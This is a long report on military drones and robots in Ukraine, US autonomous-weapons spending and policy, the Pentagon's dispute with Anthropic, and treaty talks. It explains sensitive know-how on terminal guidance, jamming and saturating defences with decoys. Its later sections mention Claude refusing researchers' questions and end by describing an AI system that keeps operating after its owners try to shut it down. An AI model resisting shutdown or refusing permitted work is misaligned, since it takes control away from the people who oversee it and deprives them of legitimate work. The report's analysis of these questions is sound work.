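People almost certainly steered the machines in the attack Zelensky described. Operators drove every ground robot at Lyptsi by hand, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says most such robots still need a constant link to an operator. The robots' software does smaller jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen.

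The surrender itself is believable, since Russian soldiers have been surrendering to flying drones since 2022. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme let a soldier arrange a meeting by text message, wait for the drone and follow it out with his hands up. In January 2026 three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, probably the first recorded case, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said more than 100 Russians had surrendered over the winter thanks to uncrewed systems. In each case the soldier is surrendering to the person watching through the camera, and somebody still has to take him prisoner.

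### What the ground robots do all day

Most Ukrainian ground robots look like flatbed trolleys on tracks and are mostly used for transport. Their monthly supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day, according to defence ministry figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The figure for comparable missions in November 2025 was 2,900. The total for the first ten months of 2026 is about 171,000.

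Growth has slowed, however. The number of missions rose by 26 percent in August, 13 percent in September and 10 percent in October.

By September Ukrainian robots had also carried out "dozens" of assaults, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Even a hundred assaults would be only about one for every 1,100 supply and evacuation runs up to August.

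The infantry depends heavily on these supply runs. The 3rd Assault Brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, which would otherwise have taken 10,000 trips by soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. One of its officers says robots handle 70 percent of the brigade's front-line supply. Zelensky overstated the benefit when he said that each of the 22,000 missions saved a life, because soldiers would have survived many of those trips on foot and robots often don't arrive. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

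Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine uses drones to attack them. LB.ua reports that 4,073 Russian robots were destroyed or disabled between January and late November, including more than 500 in August and 466 in October. Ukraine's defence ministry says these losses force Russia to use scarce armoured vehicles or soldiers to deliver supplies instead.

It is hard to say how many robots Ukraine has. Fedorov expected the army to receive 25,000 in the first half of 2026, but *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) put the fleet at several thousand in September. Either deliveries fell short, Ukraine loses robots very quickly at the front, or both.

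### Robots that fight

One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that it was operated remotely, "two days at a time". Presumably it needed fresh batteries, ammunition or repairs between shifts. Robots are well suited to guarding a fixed spot because an operator can watch a trench through a robot's camera without exposure to cold or gunfire. Ukraine did not say how often the Russians attacked, which makes the claim harder to judge.

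Ground robots also take part in attacks, usually alongside aerial drones. In one attack described by Noone, operators used three drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. In May 2026 Ukraine's 100th Brigade attacked with three robots, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. One robot distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

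Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used robots on a larger scale in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the Donetsk region between March and October. Robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions and then drove into the fortifications and exploded. Heavy drones carried other robots over the front and dropped them behind Russian lines. 24 Канал says these robots then continued autonomously, but the corps describes operators using robots to attack fortifications, which is easier to believe. The corps says it retook 277 square kilometres, though it hasn't shown how much of that the robots made possible.

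The biggest robot attack reported so far appears to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), relying on Russian accounts, reports that 28 Ukrainian ground robots advanced on Russian positions near Lyman in late October. Eighteen carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with dropped munitions and FPV drones. Ukraine had not publicly confirmed the attack by 6 November.

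The war correspondent David Axe, in *Роботи замість піхоти*, describes a Ukrainian assault that he calls the largest confirmed robot attack of the war. He notes that the Russian video of it doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack. He thinks a later attempt might succeed, since some robots cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars and Ukraine makes many. But an FPV drone costs around $500, so if the Russians need five to stop a $30,000 robot, they spend $2,500 to destroy it. Ukraine lost no infantry in the attack, which is a real gain, but at that rate it can't win by sending more robots unless it first deals with the drones.

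### How terminal guidance works

An FPV pilot flies by watching live video from the drone, and the radio link that carries the video tends to fail just before impact. The drone has to descend to hit something, so hills, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot. The target may also carry a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the pilot's signal with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so when the drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer of equal power, it receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's.

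Terminal guidance removes the need for a link during this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. A small chip on board stores what the target looks like. In each new video frame, the software searches near the target's last position for the best match, measures how far that match is from where it should be in the picture, and corrects the drone's course. It repeats this many times a second until the drone hits the target.

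A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres to its target in about 11 seconds. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 120 metres in that time, so a drone that lost its link and continued straight would miss.

Some systems can also find likely targets for the pilot, from up to two kilometres away in the best conditions, according to the CSIS study that The Decoder summarises. Recognising a target is separate from tracking it, so if the pilot marks a barn instead of a tank, the tracker will follow the barn.

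At the study's hit rates, 10 to 20 percent without terminal guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, guidance would reduce what an army spends for each hit. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100. The army would spend about $3,300 per hit without the module, at a hit rate of 15 percent, and $800 with it, at a hit rate of 75 percent.

It is unclear whether the higher rate counts every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on to a target. Counting only those would make the technology look better than it is. But the module would be worth buying even at a much lower hit rate, because it adds a fifth to the drone's price and so pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 18 percent. CSIS found that soldiers learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

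Few drones had AI assistance when Ukraine began buying it. In 2024 the army bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the roughly two million drones produced that year. Pilots steering by hand must therefore have caused nearly all the drone casualties in the war's early years.

Drones can also avoid jamming by flying on a fibre-optic cable that they unwind behind them, which gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and the enemy can follow it back to the pilot. Terminal guidance adds little weight and needs no cable.

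### Where the machines fail

Fog, heavy rain and smoke can blind a camera, and cold weather shortens battery life. A small attack drone typically flies for less than half an hour. Ground robots last longer but are slow. One unit's Termit robot made 18 supply runs in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, nearly five hours a run, which gives enemy drones plenty of time to find it.

Terrain is a bigger problem for ground robots than for drones. Infantry can climb over rubble, wade through a stream or jump a ditch, as RAND points out, while wheels and tracks get stuck. Tonya Levchuk, who runs a Ukrainian support foundation, told the Lowy Institute that engineers will need to dig wider and smoother trenches for the robots to use.

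Hills and vegetation also block radio signals close to the ground. Ukrainian crews therefore depend heavily on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, with radio and airborne relays as backups. Russia also relied on Starlink for a while. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers fitted terminals to drones at scale in January 2026, which extended the drones' range. Starlink blocked Russian military use the following month, which gave Ukraine an advantage. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that the advantage may not last, because Russia and China are working on cheaper ways to jam the service.

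A robot that drove itself would need no link, but crossing a cratered field is harder for software than following a target through the air. RAND explains that autonomous driving takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computers on the robot makes it expensive, and keeping them elsewhere means the robot again needs a vulnerable link.

According to Noone, drones on both sides are increasingly "fully autonomous". CSIS, which defines the term strictly, found no fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. Much of the difference is probably in how they use the term, since a drone that steers itself after a pilot has picked the target looks autonomous to the people below. CSIS also found that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, were still at an early experimental stage.

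Software can also mistake one object for another. The pilot catches some of these mistakes, but a machine that attacked by itself wouldn't have that check. Its developers often can't explain the model's choices.

Holding captured ground is the hardest job for a robot. Soldiers have to search cellars, help the wounded, guard prisoners and fix whatever breaks. A robot with a machine gun can stop people from crossing a field in front of it, but a soldier who gets behind it can destroy it fairly easily with a grenade.

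### How to stop a drone

Armies try to break a drone's communications link, shoot the drone down, block its path or ram it with another drone. No method works against every type of drone.

Jamming is cheap and can affect every radio-controlled drone within range, but it has no effect on a drone controlled through a cable and little on one that has already locked on to its target. Long-range attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia now builds itself, navigate partly by satellite signals. A defender can jam or falsify these signals to send a Shahed off course, though newer versions have antennas that resist this.

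Guns are the cheapest way to shoot drones down. Ukrainian teams fire machine guns at Shaheds from pickup trucks, and infantry on both sides carry shotguns to use against FPV drones. But a machine gun reaches only a kilometre or two, so Russia often flies its Shaheds above that height. A soldier with a shotgun has a few seconds to fire at best, and Meskov didn't have time to raise his rifle.

Both armies also hang nets over roads and trenches. A net can catch a small drone or set it off too far away to kill anyone. Nets need no operator or electricity, but they tear, and a second drone may fly through the hole. They are no use against a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms and carries a large warhead.

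Missiles reach higher and farther than guns and work in bad weather. The best, such as the American Patriot, can also stop ballistic missiles, which no cheaper defence can. They are expensive and slow to make, so using them on drones can leave a country with too few for the threats only they can stop.

Ukraine has responded to that shortage with interceptor drones. Radar or microphones detect an incoming Shahed, and a pilot launches a small, fast drone towards it, finds it with a camera and flies the drone into it. Terminal guidance helps with the final approach, as it does against ground targets. Zvook, the microphone network, helps teams avoid wasting interceptors because its false alarm rate is only 1.6 percent, according to CSIS.

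The interceptors need trained pilots within range and fairly clear weather, and Russia's jet-powered Shaheds are much harder to catch. Still, the interceptors have become good enough to export. Zelensky said in April that Ukrainian interceptors were already operating in the Middle East and the Gulf. Слово и дело reports that a Ukrainian brigade even used one to hit a Russian Mi-28NM attack helicopter over Russia.

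### The arithmetic of a mass attack

Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed equations for battles in which ships fire missiles at each other all at once. A simplified version works for drones. The "leakers", the drones that get through, equal the attackers minus the interceptions, or zero if the defence can stop them all:

leakers = attackers − interceptions

If a defence can stop 80 drones, an attack with 100 gets 20 through and an attack with 120 gets 40 through. Increasing the attack by a fifth, from 100 to 120 drones, therefore doubles the damage. Similarly, raising the defence's capacity from 80 to 100 would halve the number that get through in the larger attack, from 40 to 20.

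Slightly enlarging an attack can get many more drones through a defence that runs out of something, such as missiles, gun crews or time. A defence that always stops 80 percent of drones would let through 20 out of 100 and 24 out of 120, so a bigger attack would gain much less. Real defences miss some of the drones in small attacks, and do much worse once an attack exceeds what they can handle.

An attacker can use decoys to exploit the limit on interceptions. Suppose it sends 80 armed drones with 40 cheap decoys, and the defender can't tell them apart. The defence again stops 80 of the 120. On average, about 27 of the 40 that get through are armed, whereas without the decoys none would have got through. The attacker can also send a second wave of 100, all of which gets through if it arrives before the defender has reloaded.

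Prices largely determine who can afford to raise these numbers. CSIS estimated in 2025 that a Shahed costs about $35,000, so 20 more of them cost the attacker $700,000. US Army budget papers put a modern Patriot missile at roughly $4 million. The guided rockets American jets have fired at Houthi drones cost about $30,000 each, and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs about $2,500. Firing two shots at each of the 20 extra Shaheds would therefore cost the defender about $160 million with Patriots, $1.2 million with guided rockets, or $100,000 with Stings.

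| Defence | Price per shot | Cost of stopping 20 more Shaheds |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $160 million |
| Guided rocket from a jet | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | $100,000 |

These approximate public prices leave out the radar, the crew and, for the rocket, the cost of flying a fighter jet. The Shahed's price is especially uncertain, because hacked documents suggest that Iran at first charged Russia about $193,000 per drone. Even at that price, 20 Shaheds would cost less than $4 million, about as much as a single Patriot missile.

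When Iran attacked the Gulf states in 2026, they had Patriot batteries, which are suited to stopping ballistic missiles but far too expensive to use against drones. Zelensky offered to share Ukraine's experience of countering drones. Ukraine had already learned to save its few Patriots for ballistic missiles and to use guns, jammers and interceptor drones against most Shahed drones.

The main limit on using missiles against drones is supply rather than price, since a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station or a data centre worth billions. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025, while Russia, by Ukraine's count, launched more than 6,000 long-range drones that July alone. Every missile fired at a drone also leaves one fewer to stop ballistic missiles, which may do far more damage.

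The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) warns that NATO needs a breakthrough against Russia's simple, mass-produced drones. Interceptor drones may be that breakthrough against Shaheds, but soldiers have no comparable protection from an FPV drone that arrives seconds after they hear it.

### Whether machines will replace the infantry

Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, argued that units which use ground robots well could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. His corps has used robots more aggressively than most, so he knows what they can do, but he also has a reason to promote them. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, thinks drones let small formations achieve far more than their size would normally allow, which gives the forecast some support.

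The 30 percent forecast is nearly due, but no public figures show whether any unit has reached it. Such figures would be hard to interpret. Axe reports that Ukraine is short of tens of thousands of trained infantry and struggles to fill its 150 front-line brigades. A brigade with 30 percent fewer infantry may have replaced soldiers with robots, or it may have been unable to find enough recruits.

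The Lowy Institute and RAND both think people remain necessary. The Lowy Institute says Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings, hold ground and exploit opportunities. RAND expects robots to have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future. Tollast, who is more optimistic about the technology, expects Ukraine to solve autonomous driving for ground robots eventually. He thinks four-legged robots are more likely than humanoid ones, which are heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

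For now, the evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. Robots took over much of the most dangerous transport work and, in some places, guard duty. But they carried out few assaults, most of them small and many impossible to verify, and the largest ended badly. Conditions in Ukraine also suit robots, because the front moves slowly and crews can learn each route. The Debrief questions whether uncrewed systems would do as well in a fast-moving war.

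Biletskyi could still be right about the number of infantry at the front, even if armies don't get much smaller. RAND notes that remote control doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. If each of the 28 robots near Lyman had its own driver, the attack took 28 drivers, plus drone pilots to watch from above and mechanics to prepare the vehicles. These people were much safer than infantry crossing the same field, but still in danger, since an enemy that is losing to remotely controlled machines has a strong reason to look for their operators. Russia's specialised drone unit, Rubikon, already hunts Ukrainian drone pilots.

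## What armed forces are buying and what rules bind them

Armed forces order weapons years before they expect to use them, so their budgets are a rough guide to the wars they are preparing for. The guide is rough because legislatures cut requests, manufacturers deliver late, and some weapons work poorly.

### The American request for 2027

The Pentagon asked for more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology in the 2027 fiscal year, three times the 2026 level (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). Most of the money appears to be for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office the Pentagon set up in 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for it in 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, though the trade publication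 DefenseScoop found a figure of $54.6 billion in a budget document on research programmes.

The press reported this as a 24,000 percent increase, which is arithmetically correct but describes the change poorly. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so much of the money probably pays for work that other offices used to fund. The threefold rise in the total is a better measure, and it is still very large. Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish report, notes that DAWG's request nearly matches the Marine Corps' $57.2 billion. But DAWG could take up to five years to spend its money, while the Marine Corps needs that much every year.

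If DAWG's money is part of the $74 billion, about $20 billion remains, presumably most of it for defending against drones. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants counter-drone weapons to reach troops faster. On 28 September he told military lawyers to review each one within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use such weapons.

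Most of DAWG's money depends on a reconciliation bill, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, outside the yearly defence bills. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the money the department wanted this way a "one-time plus up". By 3 September, Congress had passed neither the bill that authorises defence programmes for 2027 nor the one that pays for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

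The Senate Appropriations Committee also warned that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not be enough, and recommended extra yearly money for drones and counter-drone technology, among other things, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The warning is reasonable, because a company won't build a drone factory for one year's orders unless it expects more to follow.

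### Replicator and its successor

The previous American drone programme, Replicator, fell well short of its target. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. It also hoped to make China use expensive interceptors against cheap drones. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said only hundreds had reached the forces by the deadline. That is one person's figure, and the Pentagon has kept most details secret, but Hegseth himself has said the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

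A commentary in Defense One blames Replicator's problems on persistent technical faults and drones that didn't work well with existing command systems. Range is another problem. The Switchblade 600, one of the drones chosen for Replicator, has an advertised range of a little over 40 kilometres, which would be plenty at the Ukrainian front but is only about a third of the way across the Taiwan Strait. Troops on Taiwan could use it against ships close to the beaches, but not against the ports the ships came from.

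By November 2025 the whole Replicator portfolio had moved to DAWG, then part of Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025). An official told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that DAWG's task is to match what commanders ask for with what engineers and factories can supply. Senator Roger Wicker said DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, would focus on small first-person-view drones. US forces first used one of the larger types, an American copy of the Shahed called LUCAS, against Iran in March, Verkkouutiset reports. The boats would suit a plan to meet a Chinese invasion fleet with swarms of uncrewed vessels in the Taiwan Strait.

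The Pentagon also wants a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November says that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that Congress has to authorise such a command, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it himself, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and that only its special budget and buying powers may need a law. The second account is more convincing because it identifies the statute and a precedent. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also proposed a similar command.

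### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's purchases are the easiest to check because its army uses new equipment almost immediately. Several thousand ground robots are in service, but even in Ukraine we can't tell how many of the planned 25,000 the factories delivered, because an unknown number have been lost at the front.

Russia made its drone forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2025, more than a year after Ukraine did the same. The change shows that the Russian government takes drones seriously, but Rubikon's record of hunting Ukrainian drone pilots is better evidence of what Russian units can do. Russia publishes no delivery figures for ground robots. Ukraine's count of those it has destroyed or disabled gives a rough idea of the scale, though it could count a robot twice if Russia repaired it.

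China's programmes are much harder to judge. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces displayed large uncrewed submarines, jet drones and four-legged robots. Neither the parade nor the army's procurement notices show how many of these exist or whether they work in combat. American planners are buying drones to counter China's uncrewed force, though nobody outside government can verify its size.

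| Programme | Promised or sought | In service | Combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (United States) | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by then, by one account | Unclear |
| Ground robots (Ukraine) | 25,000 in the first half of 2026 | Several thousand in September 2026 | Over 31,000 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026 |
| Ground robots (Russia) | No public figure | No public figure | Over 4,000 lost in 2026, by Ukraine's count |
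| Uncrewed systems (China) | Procurement notices | No reliable public figure | None known by China's own forces |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and training for the people who will use the weapon.

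The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, although officials sometimes say it does. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, provided the weapon is predictable enough to make that decision meaningful. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

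The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It is right that one fixed rule would work badly, since a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone searching a town for soldiers could wait for an operator's answer. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive explains neither what an appropriate level is nor who decides. That objection is also right, because outsiders can check almost nothing if officials can reinterpret the standard for each weapon.

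The Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels of autonomy. A person picks the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile. An operator-supervised weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon picks its targets with nobody in a position to intervene. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating these categories rather than replacing them.

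Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. They review it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A working group prepares the material for these officials. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

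Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, as long as they don't target people. A gun that automatically shoots down drones over an airfield would usually be exempt. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed machines or mines, even though a mine explodes with no human decision at the time.

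It also leaves out software that isn't itself a weapon, such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of a weapon system. That would close a gap, because under the current rules, if software chose a hundred targets and a person approved them too quickly to check any, every missile used would still count as semi-autonomous.

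### Whether the policy changed in 2026

In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrinal guide to choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces its report. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true if the official meant current practice, since the chapter concerns weapons that US forces might use later.

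Congress may write some of these rules into law. A Senate committee's defence bill would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the bill for still not explaining what human judgment would look like. The ability to stop a weapon is useful only if operators have the time and information to judge when to do so, and the bill leaves the Pentagon to ensure that they do.

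### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a private company, Anthropic, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. The military was already using the company's model, Claude, on classified systems, reportedly including for the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets by themselves. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

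After the talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March under two laws. The government normally applies this label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label keeps defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected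 that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. The dissenting judge thought the law required evidence of malicious intent, which nobody had found.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's influence over Claude through training and possible updates. Part of this reasoning would apply to any commercial model, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can release new versions. Anthropic differed from the others because it had told the Pentagon in advance where it would refuse.

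The two sides still give different accounts of what Anthropic's terms prohibit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that they also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic has defended in public, and outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the contract. Freedom Bunker, again citing CNBC, reports that US forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This weakens the claim that the model was an immediate danger, although the Pentagon may have needed time to replace it.

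In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company and warned that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation was still in force in late November.

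Claude is far too large to run on a small drone's chip, and the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon had a robot ready to use it. Claude would be more useful for turning a commander's orders into instructions for many machines. Whether that makes a weapon "fully autonomous" depends on how much the commander leaves undecided.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary law of war applies to them. Governments have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule that all the others want.

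The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. A group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. All three have long argued that the existing law of war is enough.

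Russia did the most to slow the conference down. Diplomats said its procedural objections caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Ukraine, which relies on armed drones as much as any country, was among those that supported or would accept a new protocol, LB.ua reported.

The conference works by consensus, so there was no vote count. The compromise gives the experts two years to write an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. In a UN General Assembly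 committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. A majority is enough to pass such a call there, but the Assembly can't impose a treaty on anyone.

China has said it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but in earlier papers it defined the weapons to be banned as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn by themselves in ways people don't expect. Hardly any army would want to buy such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would affect almost no current programmes.

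The supporters could negotiate a treaty without the objectors, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be even harder to enforce, because a software update can let a drone attack without waiting for approval, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

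### Commanding many machines

American purchases mostly suggest that a few people will command many machines. In January 2026 DAWG, the navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-screen orders into actions by a group of uncrewed vehicles, according to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The November memo on Autonomous Warfare Command orders new military career fields in robotics. A force would have less need for this software and these career fields if it expected its machines to fight alone.

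But an operator's control weakens as the number of machines grows. If one person supervises 100 drones and each needs approval for an attack once every five minutes, that person has three seconds for each decision. Approval at that speed is mostly a formality, and the obvious remedies are to hire more operators or let the drones attack without approval. Jamming adds to the pressure to remove the approval step, because a drone that has lost its link can't receive approval.

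Machines are most likely to fight without detailed human control when they defend a base or ship against a mass drone attack. Such an attack leaves people little time to decide, the targets are machines, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts many such defences from senior review. Autonomous attacks on people are a much bigger step, and none of the public programmes clearly depends on them.

Purchases are also an uncertain guide to future wars because governments buy weapons for other reasons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that DAWG would buy heavily at first and then cut back, to keep factories active without producing too many drones. That plan serves industrial policy as much as war planning. US Southern Command wants drones partly to use against drug traffickers. A country may also buy weapons to deter a war.

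Plans for robots have a poor record. In 2000 Congress set a goal that one-third of the military's ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. By then the army had thousands of small bomb-disposal robots but no uncrewed combat vehicles in regular service. The present plans rest on better evidence, since Ukraine and Russia use such machines every day. But nobody has yet shown that these machines can keep up with a fast-moving force, and the army's new deadlines for robotic combat vehicles and breaching equipment are in 2028.

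The budgets are better evidence of how planners expect to fight than of what would start the war. DAWG's boats and long-range drones would be useful for defending Taiwan whatever China's reason for invading. The closest item to spending on a contest over compute is the $29.5 billion request for the AI Arsenal, which is for building American data centres, not for seizing other countries'.

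## Machines that act outside their commanders' control

Autonomous weapons can attack targets that their commanders did not intend. Air-defence batteries, for example, have killed people by mistaking friendly jets for missiles. Automated forces on two sides could also escalate a crisis faster than anyone could intervene. Automated trading systems have set off similar rapid reactions on stock exchanges, but as far as anyone knows, this has not happened in war. In the most extreme case, an AI system would keep operating after its owners tried to shut it down, and an army might have to fight a system that no state controls.

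### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computers compare each object's speed, height and path with those of known threats. The crew sees the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends a coded radio challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In automatic mode, the battery fires at anything it classes as a threat unless the crew stops it. When the battery is not in automatic mode, a crew member has to order the shot.

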